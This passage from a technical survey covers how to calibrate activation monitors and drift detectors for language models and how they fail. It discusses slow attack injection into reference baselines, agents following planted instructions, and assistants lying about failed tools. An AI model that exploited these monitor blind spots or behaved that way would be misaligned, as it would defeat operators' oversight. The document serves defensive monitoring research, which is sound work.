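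### One stream and a small calibration set

An activation monitor often has only the live stream and a limited set of benign activations. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) adapts e-detectors to this situation.

1. The bettor uses earlier observations to propose a witness function that should score higher after the change than before it, along with a betting fraction.
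2. The next observation arrives. The return is its score minus the average score of a calibration set collected before monitoring began.
3. The method updates the Shiryaev–Roberts total and raises an alarm if it has reached the threshold.

The bets would be exactly fair if they used the true average score before the change. The calibration set only estimates this average, and the estimate is reliable only if the witness function is independent of the calibration set. So the bettor can't train on the calibration set or even look at past returns, because those returns contain calibration averages.

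Suppose a bettor broke this rule by using a network that had memorised the calibration set and scored every observation in it 0. If new benign observations scored 0.5, each return would be 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the total would pass 10,000 after 35 observations, although nothing had changed.

The bettor instead learns from the stream alone. It estimates when a change most likely happened, labels the observations before that point 0 and those after it 1, and trains a classifier to separate them. If there has been no change, the classifier learns only noise, which doesn't help it predict the next observation.

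Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a large calibration set, the average run length is at least the threshold. The proof assumes that the calibration set and the stream are independent. It also assumes that the witness functions are bounded and come from a class simple enough that their calibration averages converge uniformly to the true averages. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the evidence for small calibration sets comes from simulations.

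The average run length exceeded its target with calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 observations, except when a set of 10 was used with a target of 10,000. The other experiments therefore used sets of 30. However, the simulations with a learned witness function used data with only five dimensions, while activations have thousands.

The time to a false alarm can also vary widely between calibration sets, which an average run length doesn't show. In one simulation, the witness function was fixed and its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the average of 30 calibration scores has a standard error of about 0.04. In about one calibration set in six, the average is too low by at least that much. Returns are then too high by at least 0.04 on average, and with λ = 0.5 a typical bettor's wealth grows by 1.4% or more per observation although nothing has changed. Even with a threshold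 of 10,000, such a monitor would probably raise a false alarm within its first thousand observations. If the calibration average is too high by the same amount, the monitor almost never raises one. These very long runs can bring the overall average above 10,000, so this is a marginal guarantee, like that of an ordinary conformal threshold. With 1,000 calibration observations, an error of one standard error would be too small to make a typical bettor's wealth grow.

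Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiments on three sources of data. They compared bettors that learn from embeddings, which are vectors a separate network computes from a text or image, with bettors that use yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model. They also included an ensemble that averaged the two.

| Data | What changed | Fastest adaptive monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning ambiance, from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions, then ensemble |
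| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills, from 17% to 64%, or white crowns, from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI | Update of the drafting model | Ensemble and embeddings |

The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. Each observation was the set of edits a clinician made to an AI draft. After the update, clinicians had to remove unnecessary content less often, and the language model's proposed questions identified this change.

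On the reviews and the clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected the change faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm target. One fixed monitor for the reviews was slow even though its direction was based on a written description of the change. Apparently, the right direction in an embedding space is hard to find from a description of the change alone.

Zhou and colleagues checked false alarms on unchanged streams of reviews and photographs, but only for the bettors that don't use a language model. The results were consistent with the targets. They argue that the bettors that use a language model are equally valid, because the model affects only the choice of features and bases that choice on past observations.

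### Alarms at any step of a session

Many monitors watch sessions that end, such as a conversation or an AI agent's task. They score every step and can raise an alarm at any of them. If each step has a 1% false-alarm rate and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 steps is about 18%.

To control false alarms over a whole session, the operator runs the frozen monitor on benign sessions, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold by ranking these maxima. A session causes an alarm at some step exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole session. Steps within a session may depend on one another in any way, because each session counts as one observation. False alarms still add up over many sessions, as they do over single inputs. An operator who retrains the monitor has to calibrate it again.

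Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, combine this calibration with a learned measure of evidence. They want to stop AI agents that are going to fail, so a false alarm is an alarm on a task that the agent would have completed correctly. A separate model, the verifier, scores each step. From one part of the calibration data, they estimate

M_t = (probability of the scores so far if the agent will fail) / (probability of the same scores if it will succeed).

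A logistic regression for each step estimates this ratio. With the exact probabilities, M_t would be the wealth of an optimal bettor, and the threshold 1/α would be valid without calibration. But because the probabilities are estimated, the expected value of M_t for successful tasks can exceed 1, and a bad estimate can cause false alarms. Ramdas's two-sample test doesn't have this weakness. Its bets are fair under the null because x and y then come from the same distribution, so a bad classifier only reduces power.

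Sadhuka and colleagues therefore apply the calibration-conditional rule to the maxima of M_t on successful tasks in the other part of the data. The table shows the results with a false-alarm limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. Few operators would accept such a high limit, but it makes the differences easy to see.

| Measure of evidence | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Power |
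|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score | Uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio | Randomised version of 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio | Calibrated on maxima | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score | Calibrated on maxima | 12% | 36% |

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) found much less benefit from the estimated ratio. Its simpler monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a single calibrated threshold, which amounts to calibrating on each session's lowest safety score. The paper compares this monitor with E-valuator on mathematical problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and FineHarm, a dataset of harmful single answers.

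With calibrated thresholds, E-valuator and the simple monitor both kept false alarms within their limits. The uncalibrated version of E-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on mathematical solutions by Mistral 7B, a small open model. When both methods used calibration-conditional thresholds, they had about the same power on the mathematical problems. E-valuator had more power on the conversations, and the simple monitor had more on FineHarm. Among the failures that each method detected, the simple monitor raised its alarms earlier. On the mathematical problems, it raised them about halfway through the solution.

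The two studies may differ because of their verifiers. On HotpotQA, Sadhuka and colleagues asked a general-purpose language model to state a probability, which often produces only a few distinct scores. Schirmer and colleagues used models trained to judge mathematical steps or harmful text. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between the two methods. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematical verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation, power fell from more than 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%.

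*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies whole-session calibration to activations. Its probe reads a middle layer of a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, and predicts whether the robot is about to fail. The method chooses a threshold that, with 90% confidence, both limits false alarms and detects a minimum share of failures in time. If no threshold can do both, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the targets.

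In all the remaining runs, the jointly calibrated threshold kept the false-alarm rate within its limit on new attempts at familiar tasks. A marginal threshold based on session maxima did so in only 57 to 71% of runs, which is consistent with a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. Neither guarantee applies to tasks absent from both training and calibration. On those tasks, the jointly calibrated threshold still met the limit in 40 to 86% of runs, depending on the target, and the marginal one in at most 21%.

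## What happens when benign activations are dependent or change over time?

The false-alarm guarantees can fail if the operator counts correlated activations as independent, or if benign traffic stops resembling the reference sample. Treating each conversation, user or task as a single observation solves the dependence problem but leaves a much smaller sample. Benign drift has no general solution, because a valid test is supposed to detect any change, including a harmless one. Operators can allow for some kinds of drift, but each method adds an assumption about what benign change looks like.

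### Fifty tokens from one conversation

Suppose an operator compares a fixed probe's average score on 100 reference and 100 monitored conversations, using 50 tokens from each conversation. If the tokens were independent, the average over n tokens would have variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one score. If every pair of tokens within a conversation has correlation ρ, the variance of a conversation's average is

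(σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With n = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the bracket is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the real standard error is √10.8, or about 3.3, times the one the operator calculates. The one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645 calculated standard errors is therefore only 0.50 real ones. When nothing has changed, the one-sided test raises a false alarm about 31% of the time, and a two-sided 5% test about 55%.

Training makes this worse. For the best linear probe on ten independent coordinates, the correct threshold was 4.28. If tokens have a correlation of 0.2 in every coordinate, that threshold gives a false alarm 99.8% of the time.

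Recording more conversations doesn't help, because the factor of 10.8 stays the same. Recording more tokens per conversation barely helps either. The 5,000 tokens in each sample are equivalent to about 463 independent ones. Recording 500 tokens per conversation would raise this *effective sample size* only to 496, and it can never exceed 1/ρ = 5 per conversation.

Correlation also biases the "unbiased" MMD estimate. The estimate leaves out each token's pairing with itself but keeps its pairings with other tokens from the same conversation. These pairs are unusually similar and occur only within a sample, so the estimate is positive on average even if the two distributions are identical.

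Condensing each prompt into one vector removes the correlation between tokens but not between prompts. If each user sends ten prompts whose scores have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large as the operator assumes, and the one-sided test has a false-alarm rate of about 12%.

### How long the correlation lasts

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this dependence in five open language models, including Llama 3 8B. They centred the activations and scaled them to have an average squared length of 1. They then computed the autocorrelation, which is the average inner product between activations a given number of tokens apart. Its sum over all distances grew with depth in every model.

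The correlation between token activations within a text levels off at long distances instead of falling to zero, because each text has its own average activation. An operator who keeps only every hundredth token therefore still has correlated data. Subtracting each text's average removes this long-range correlation, but also the information a monitor needs to detect that a whole conversation is unusual.

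Cagnetta and Acevedo's proposed explanation is that deeper layers represent more abstract properties, such as topic, which stay the same over long stretches of text. They tested this by removing single features from the activations. Removing a persistent feature reduced the autocorrelation by 3 to 13%, while removing a short-lived one reduced it by at most 0.7%. Scores from a probe for topic or intent may therefore be more strongly correlated than these averages suggest, so an operator should measure the correlation on the probe's own scores.

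The distribution of activations also changes with position in a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that activations occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, and that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. If monitored conversations are longer than the reference ones, a test on single tokens may detect only the difference in length.

### Shuffling and calibrating by whole conversation

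The permutation test stays valid if the operator shuffles whole conversations instead of tokens. Conversations that are independent and come from one distribution are exchangeable, no matter how the tokens inside them depend on one another. Shuffling single tokens scatters each conversation across both samples, so the shuffled statistics vary too little. In the example with 50 tokens, shuffling tokens gives a false-alarm rate of 31%, the same as the textbook threshold.

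The smallest possible p-value then depends on the number of conversations, however many tokens they contain.

A conversation may still be too small a unit. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends analysing whole interaction histories, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed their results into later steps. The unit may have to be a whole customer, as in sample splitting. Larger units are safer, but the same data contains fewer of them.

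Some dependence affects all users at once, for example when a news event prompts many to ask about the same thing. The operator can then shuffle whole days, which is a form of *block permutation*. With 14 reference days and one monitored day, there are only 15 labellings, so the p-value can't fall below 6.7%. An alarm at the 5% level needs at least 19 reference days. The days must also be exchangeable, which they aren't if weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic. Neighbouring blocks usually remain slightly correlated, which makes the test only approximately valid.

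Dependence reduces the effective size of a calibration set in the same way. Suppose 3,000 benign prompts come from 40 customers, and each customer's prompts are closely related. The operator then has only 40 independent units, fewer than the 59 needed for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

The false-alarm rate for a whole task also depends on how often the alarms on its prompts coincide, and Gao points out that this can't be estimated by collecting more data on single prompts. Published datasets sometimes have the same units in both their training and test sets. In one benchmark Gao used, 207 of the 969 distinct requests in the official test set also appeared in the training set.

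*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) treats each response as one unit when calibrating a monitor. The monitor reruns each prompt on a trusted server and looks for tokens that differ from those the user received. Small numerical differences between servers also cause harmless mismatches. For Llama 3.2 3B, these affected 0.4% of tokens but 41% of responses, with an average of 0.83 mismatches per response. If the mismatches were independent and the responses equally long, about 56% of responses would have at least one. The gap suggests that mismatches cluster, though differences in response length may explain some of it.

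The monitor records whether each response contains a mismatch larger than numerical noise is likely to produce, then uses a betting test to check whether such responses have become more common than in calibration. It needs no assumption about how tokens within a response depend on one another. With the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, it raised none in 1,000 resampled benign streams of 250 responses for each of four models. Raising an alarm at the first token that an earlier method classed as dangerous produced false alarms in at least 98% of the benign streams.

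The betting tests from the previous section also need to treat each conversation as one unit. Suppose a bettor compares a reference conversation about law with a monitored one about cooking, one pair of tokens at a time. After a few pairs, the bettor can use its network to distinguish the two conversations and win the remaining bets, even if both samples contain the same mix of topics overall. At a gain of 20% per pair, 17 pairs raise the bettor's wealth from 1 to more than 20, which triggers a false alarm. Betting once per pair of conversations avoids this if the conversations are independent.

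### Correct alarms about harmless changes

Suppose 10% of reference prompts and 15% of monitored prompts involve programming, and nothing else has changed. The distributions differ, so the null hypothesis is false and a valid test should reject it. If the detector's score identifies programming prompts perfectly, a one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm about 28% of the time with 100 prompts per sample and about 96% of the time with 1,000.

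When benign activations change over time, the test can raise alarms that are statistically correct but waste the time of an operator looking for attacks. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't limit how often this happens. A small p-value is evidence that something changed, but it doesn't indicate whether the change is dangerous.

If benign scores drift after a single-input monitor's threshold is set, its false-alarm rate can change. Suppose benign scores are standard normal and the operator sets the threshold at 2.33 for a 1% false-alarm rate. If new users or topics raise the average benign score by 0.5, the rate rises to 3.4%. At a million benign prompts a day, that is 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. One of Gao's agent monitors had a target rate of 10% but a rate of almost 20% on new tasks.

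### Model updates

Updating a model can change its activations even if users send the same prompts. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and scored them again after up to twelve kinds of model update. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information or prompts that the model should refuse. Across several layers and training runs, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

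Duan measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The table shows how often the AUC fell by at least 0.05 and how often it ended below 0.70, a level Duan considers unusable.

| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
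| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA (the same on a quantized model) | 54% | 14% |

The type of probe also mattered. Across all updates, 57% of the comparisons for personal-information probes showed a fall of at least 0.05, compared with only 8% for refusal probes.

Probes retrained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance. The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different direction. Duan also repaired probes without labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

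These results don't measure how the false-alarm rate changes at the old threshold. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, the AUC stays the same, but the false-alarm rate in the earlier example rises from 1% to 3.4%. Operators therefore need to recalibrate even when an update leaves the AUC unchanged.

An operator who keeps the benign prompts as well as their activations can more easily separate a change in traffic from the effect of a model update. The operator can run the old prompts through the updated model to get a new reference sample, then compare it with activations from current traffic. Both sets of activations come from the same model, so this comparison tests for a change in traffic. To isolate the effect of the update, the operator can compare the old and new activations for the same prompts.

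### Attacks in the reference sample

A reference sample may contain unnoticed attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that, with a conformal threshold, these usually lead to missed attacks rather than extra false alarms.

With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 10th highest score. If 20 inputs are attacks and all of them score above the benign inputs, the threshold is the 10th highest attack score. The monitor then raises almost no false alarms but misses about half of all similar attacks. If the detector is so poor that the 20 attacks have the lowest scores, the threshold is the 10th highest of the 980 benign scores, and the expected false-alarm rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.02%.

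Removing every calibration input that looks suspicious can do more harm. If all 1,000 inputs are benign and the operator deletes the 20 highest scores, a threshold at the 10th highest remaining score was originally the 30th highest, so the expected false-alarm rate is about 3%. The paper instead proposes having people label a small number of suspected outliers, such as 50, to decide which to remove.

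An attack already under way when the operator records the reference sample becomes part of the two-sample test's baseline. If 2% of the reference prompts and 3% of the monitored prompts are attacks of the same kind, squared MMD is one ninth of what it would be with a clean reference. The test may also raise an alarm when the attacks stop, because MMD measures a difference in either direction.

### Testing for more than a tolerated difference

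An operator can ask whether the distributions differ by more than some tolerance ε, as in the audit for behavioural shift. The kernel closeness test of Zhou and colleagues, which uses a normal approximation instead of shuffled labels, measures the difference as

NAMMD = MMD² / (4K − E[k(x, x′)] − E[k(y, y′)]),

where K is the highest value of the kernel, which is 1 for the Gaussian. The denominator is smaller when the observations within each sample are similar. Zhou and colleagues found that, at the same MMD, such concentrated distributions are easier to tell apart, so they count the difference as larger. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds

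ε + 1.645 · σ̂/√m,

where m is the size of each sample and σ̂/√m is the estimated standard error.

The operator can choose ε by measuring the difference between two samples that are acceptably close, such as traffic from two ordinary months. Zhou and colleagues tried this on image features from a neural network. They divided 1,000 classes of photographs into ten groups, according to how much a classifier's average confidence differed between an old and a new dataset, and used one group to set ε. With 150 images per sample, the test rejected about 5% of the time or less for groups whose confidence gap was no larger than that group's, and more often for groups with a larger gap.

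The guarantee holds only for large samples of independent observations, and the test treats ε as known although the operator usually has to estimate it. A more serious problem for an attack monitor is that attacks can produce a smaller kernel distance than a harmless change in usage. Raising the share of programming prompts from 10% to 15% moves the average feature vector by 0.05 times the distance between programming and other prompts. If 1% of prompts become attacks, the average moves by 0.01 times the distance between attacks and benign prompts. When the two distances are equal, the harmless change produces a squared MMD 25 times as large, so a tolerance that permits it would also permit the attacks.

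### Reweighting benign data

Reweighting is more specific because the operator names the kind of drift to allow. Suppose 10% of calibration prompts involve programming, and the current threshold flags 5.5% of benign programming prompts and 0.5% of other benign prompts. The overall false-alarm rate is 1%. If programming prompts grow to 30% of benign traffic, the rate doubles to 2%.

The operator can correct for this by giving each calibration score a weight w, equal to its topic's current share of traffic divided by its share in calibration. Here the weights are 3 for programming and 7/9 for everything else. The weighted conformal p-value for a new input with score S is

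p = (w_new + total weight of calibration scores at least as high as S) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration scores).

The false-alarm guarantee holds again if the weights are correct and benign scores within each topic have the same distribution as before. Weighting cannot correct for a topic that is missing from the calibration set. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, so 1,000 calibration prompts weighted this way are equivalent to about 690 equally weighted ones.

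*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to continuous monitoring. It builds on the *conformal test martingale*, which bets on each new conformal p-value, as Farran's method does. The ordinary version raises an alarm about any detectable shift, even a benign one. WATCH uses weighted p-values and updates the weights with a classifier that learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

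WATCH monitors a model that predicts labels Y from inputs X. A second martingale uses only the inputs and starts the reweighting when it detects a shift. If both martingales eventually raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main one does, the relationship between X and Y has probably changed.

In an experiment on medical spending, the mix of people changed after 500 of 3,000 observations in a way that didn't make the predictions less reliable. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. With images, WATCH raised an alarm about severe changes in brightness but not about mild or moderate ones. Adapting barely slowed detection when the relationship between inputs and labels changed. On the medical data, WATCH took an average of 116 observations, compared with 115 for the ordinary martingale.

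The guarantee assumes that the distribution of Y given X stays the same and that the weights are exactly correct. An alarm caused by badly estimated weights therefore counts as a correct rejection. The general theorem also requires *bag sufficiency*, meaning that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding a counterexample to their original theorem. Their experiments use independent observations, which automatically satisfy bag sufficiency, but successive tokens in a conversation generally don't satisfy it.

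Most activation monitors can't use WATCH directly because live prompts arrive without labels. An operator could estimate the weights from the activations alone, but this might correct for attacks as well as harmless changes. If attacks became common, the calibration inputs that resemble them would get more weight, which would raise the threshold. It is safer to base the weights on properties that the operator has decided are harmless, such as language or topic.

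### Recalibrating after a change

When no adjustment fits, the operator has to collect new benign data. Xie notes that after detecting a change, the operator may have to suspend the old calibration guarantee and rebuild it for the new conditions. Until then, the operator needs another safeguard, such as human review.

Gao's bound covers a single calibration, so frequent recalibration weakens the overall confidence. If an operator recalibrates every month with independent data and 95% confidence each time, the chance that at least one threshold in a year exceeds its target false-alarm rate could be as high as 46%. Dividing the 5% risk by twelve for each calibration limits the yearly chance to 5%, but for a 1% target rate it raises the minimum from 299 to 546 independent benign units per month.

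Someone also has to check that the new data are benign. If the operator refreshes the reference sample automatically from recent traffic, an attacker who increases the number of attacks slowly enough can make them part of the new baseline. A false-alarm guarantee does not ensure that the monitor will detect an adversary who adapts to it, because even a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies the guarantee.

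## How have calibrated activation monitors performed in experiments?

Calibrated activation monitors have mostly kept false alarms within their limits when the test data resembled the calibration data. But they missed many of the cases they were meant to detect, and on new agent tasks their false-alarm rate was almost twice the limit. Tests on whole batches have done better, but so far these results come from text embeddings and image classifiers, not language model activations.

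### Four settings with locked thresholds

In a 2026 audit, Gao checked whether probes that rank examples well also make useful alarms. The table shows what the monitors predict in each setting and what counts as one unit. A unit is benign if the predicted event didn't happen.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | One unit | Benign units for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation | A prompt | 69 |
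| LASR | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse, before it writes anything | A request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will follow instructions planted in a tool's output | A security case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | A task template | 23 |

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses only the text and other visible information, one that uses activations, and one that combines the two. Gao trained the monitors on one part of the data and set the thresholds on another, using the calibration-conditional rule with 95% confidence and false-alarm targets of 5% and 10%. The thresholds did not change during testing. For AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, Gao fixed the whole protocol before collecting any test results. The other two analyses are retrospective, because Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks.

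The AgentDojo rates are computed per case. In each case, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool's output that contains a planted instruction, and the monitor scores the agent's activations just before its next step. The agent attempts each case ten times with random sampling, so some attempts may be safe and others unsafe. A case has a false alarm if at least one safe attempt scores above the threshold, and a detection if at least one unsafe attempt does. A case with both kinds of attempt counts toward both rates. A low false-alarm rate is hard to achieve because every safe attempt is another chance of a false alarm.

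### Good ranking, poor detection

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (called AUC in Duan's study), which is the chance that a positive example scores higher than a benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares AUROC with the false-alarm and detection rates on the test data.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% target | Detected, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Detected, 10% target |
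|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
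| | Activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Text | 0.850 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |
| | Activations | 0.874 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |
| | Both | 0.871 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

Gao had required at least 80% detection at both targets, and no monitor reached that.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still detect few attacks at low false-alarm rates, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose 10% of benign inputs score above every attack, while the attacks score above the other 90%. The AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 10% detects nothing. Similarly, on AgentDojo, a probe on activations averaged over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, yet it detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% false-alarm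 target and only four at the 10% target. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while alarms are counted over whole cases.

On Models Under Pressure, the small calibration set was part of the problem. With 69 benign prompts, the 5% threshold had to be the highest calibration score, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of only 1.4%. A larger set would have allowed a lower threshold and probably more detections. On LASR, which had 372 benign requests, the problem was that the scores overlapped too much. An ordinary 5% threshold without the confidence margin would have raised the activation monitor's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%.

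A monitor with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. In an exploratory analysis of LASR, Gao trained the activation monitor to rank well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% target rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% target lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### Too few benign tasks

On ST-WebAgentBench, the activation monitor ranked well but never received a threshold, because the calibration data contained only 23 benign templates. At 95% confidence, a 10% false-alarm target requires at least 29 templates and a 5% target requires at least 59. The monitors therefore abstained. An abstaining monitor has a false-alarm rate of zero, which would look like a success if the abstention weren't reported.

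The 173 usable test runs yielded 2,237 scored steps but only 28 benign templates. Each template counts only once, so recording more steps from the same tasks wouldn't have helped.

### Twice the permitted false alarms

AgentDojo had enough benign cases to set a threshold, but the false-alarm rate on the test tasks exceeded the 10% target. The activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 benign cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20%).

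The threshold was the fifth highest of 100 calibration scores, so the expected false-alarm rate was about 5%. According to Gao, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.17% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The distributions probably differed. The test cases involved different user tasks from the calibration cases, as a deployed agent's future work would.

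The alarms were also unevenly spread across AgentDojo's simulated task environments. At the 5% target, all the detections and both of the text monitor's false alarms occurred in the environment that simulates Slack, a messaging service. That monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% in Slack, so a monitor can meet its target on average and still interrupt one group of users far more often than the target suggests.

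The results also depended on the number of attempts. When Gao used only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the combined monitor had a false-alarm rate of 11.8%, against a target of 10%, and detected 64.3% of positive cases. Its detection rate ranged from 0 to 95.7% depending on which of the ten attempts was used. These detection rates are rough estimates because there were so few positive cases. Even with all ten attempts, the test had 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, and the activation monitor's 52.6% detection rate had a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 69%.

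### What the activations added

Adding activations to the text monitor improved detection in two settings. At the 5% target, detection rose by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points on LASR (8 to 14). At the 10% target, the gain was 4 points on LASR and too uncertain to distinguish from zero on Models Under Pressure. Adding activations didn't improve detection on AgentDojo at either target.

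LASR's test and training requests overlap, and 52 of the shared requests were in the part used for calibration. On the 762 test requests that did not appear in training, the combined monitor had a detection rate of 70.7% at the 5% false-alarm target, with an actual false-alarm rate of 2.1%. It still outperformed the text monitor by 8 percentage points. The overlap therefore does not explain the gain from activations or the failure to reach 80% detection.

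A frozen model computes its activations from its input, so they can make some of the input's information easier to extract but can't add to it. Recording them takes little extra compute. In a separate measurement on the agent's model, recording one layer added no measurable delay when the model processed one input at a time. The text monitors for LASR and AgentDojo, by contrast, relied partly on forecasts from a second model with 14 billion parameters.

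The four settings aren't a random sample of monitoring problems, so the audit can't show how often activation monitors fail in general. Both agent experiments used a single layer of one small model, and the AgentDojo cases covered only one kind of attack. None of the attackers adapted to the monitor, and Gao didn't measure how much work it takes people to review the alarms.

### Distance from safe conversations

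The probes in the audit learn from examples of what they should detect. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead studies failures missing from the training data. Its benchmark, MOOD, provides a restricted training set and seven kinds of failure excluded from that set, including jailbreaks, scheming, extreme flattery and insecure code.

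The researchers trained a *guard model*, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and then added one or both of two detectors for unusual conversations. The first measures the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's final-layer activations and a Gaussian fitted to safe training conversations. The second measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly. The activations therefore come from the monitoring model rather than the model being monitored.

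The table shows results for a guard model with 9 billion parameters and a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last column gives the share of safe test conversations that each monitor flagged after the researchers translated them into Swahili.

| Monitor | Detected, average over eight unsafe test sets | Jailbreaks detected | Insecure code detected | Harmless Swahili flagged |
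|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 0.6% | 97.8% |

The average includes one set of familiar unsafe conversations, and every monitor detected about 91% of those. On the seven excluded kinds of failure alone, adding both detectors raised average detection from about 31% to 39%, with much of the gain coming from jailbreaks. In another model family, the best combination built on a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger without a detector. But no monitor detected more than a few percent of the insecure code or of the cases where an assistant lied about a missing or failed tool.

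The Mahalanobis detector helped most with failures whose activations lay away from the line that separates familiar safe and unsafe conversations. Feng and colleagues suggest that a guard model can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training, so an unfamiliar conversation may still produce activations like those of familiar ones.

The researchers set the threshold on the same 2,160 safe test conversations that define the 1% false-alarm rate. This probably matters little, because neither the guard model nor the Gaussian was trained on those conversations, and the researchers tuned only the weight that combines the scores. With so many conversations, the false-alarm rate on new ones of the same kind should stay within a few tenths of a percentage point of 1%.

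The Swahili result is a much bigger problem for an operator, because a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar traffic flagged nearly every harmless conversation in a new language. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data lowered the share of harmless Swahili conversations it flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, without reducing average detection. However, someone first had to recognise the new traffic as harmless, and 7.6% is still more than seven times the 1% target.

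### A batch test for attempts to copy a model

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* has the most detailed evidence on batches of language model traffic. Its detector embeds each query with a separate, fixed text encoder instead of using the served model's activations. It then computes the MMD between a window of 1,500 queries and benign reference batches. The kernel averages four Gaussians with bandwidths based on the median distance, so it is not trained on attacks.

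The method sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between pairs of benign batches. Across 14 combinations of attack and benign traffic, the false-alarm rate was 0.3%. The detector flagged 59.0% of windows when 5% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% when 10% did, and all windows when 25% or more did.

A threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores should produce about 5% false alarms, but the measured rate was 0.3%. The rates differ because the detector averages the monitored window's score over 20 reference batches, while each calibration score uses only one pair. Averaging reduces noise, so benign windows rarely reach a threshold based on the noisier calibration scores. With a single reference batch, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%, close to the expected 5%. The mismatch made the test stricter here, but the method does not guarantee a 0.3% rate.

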